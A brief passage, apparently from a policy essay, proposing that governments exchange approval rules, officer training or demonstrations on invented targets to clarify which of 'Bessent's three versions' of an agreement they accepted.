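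The governments could still exchange less sensitive things, such as their approval rules, their officer training, or a demonstration on invented targets. These exchanges wouldn't prove what happens in a war, but they would force the governments to say which of Bessent's three versions they had agreed to.
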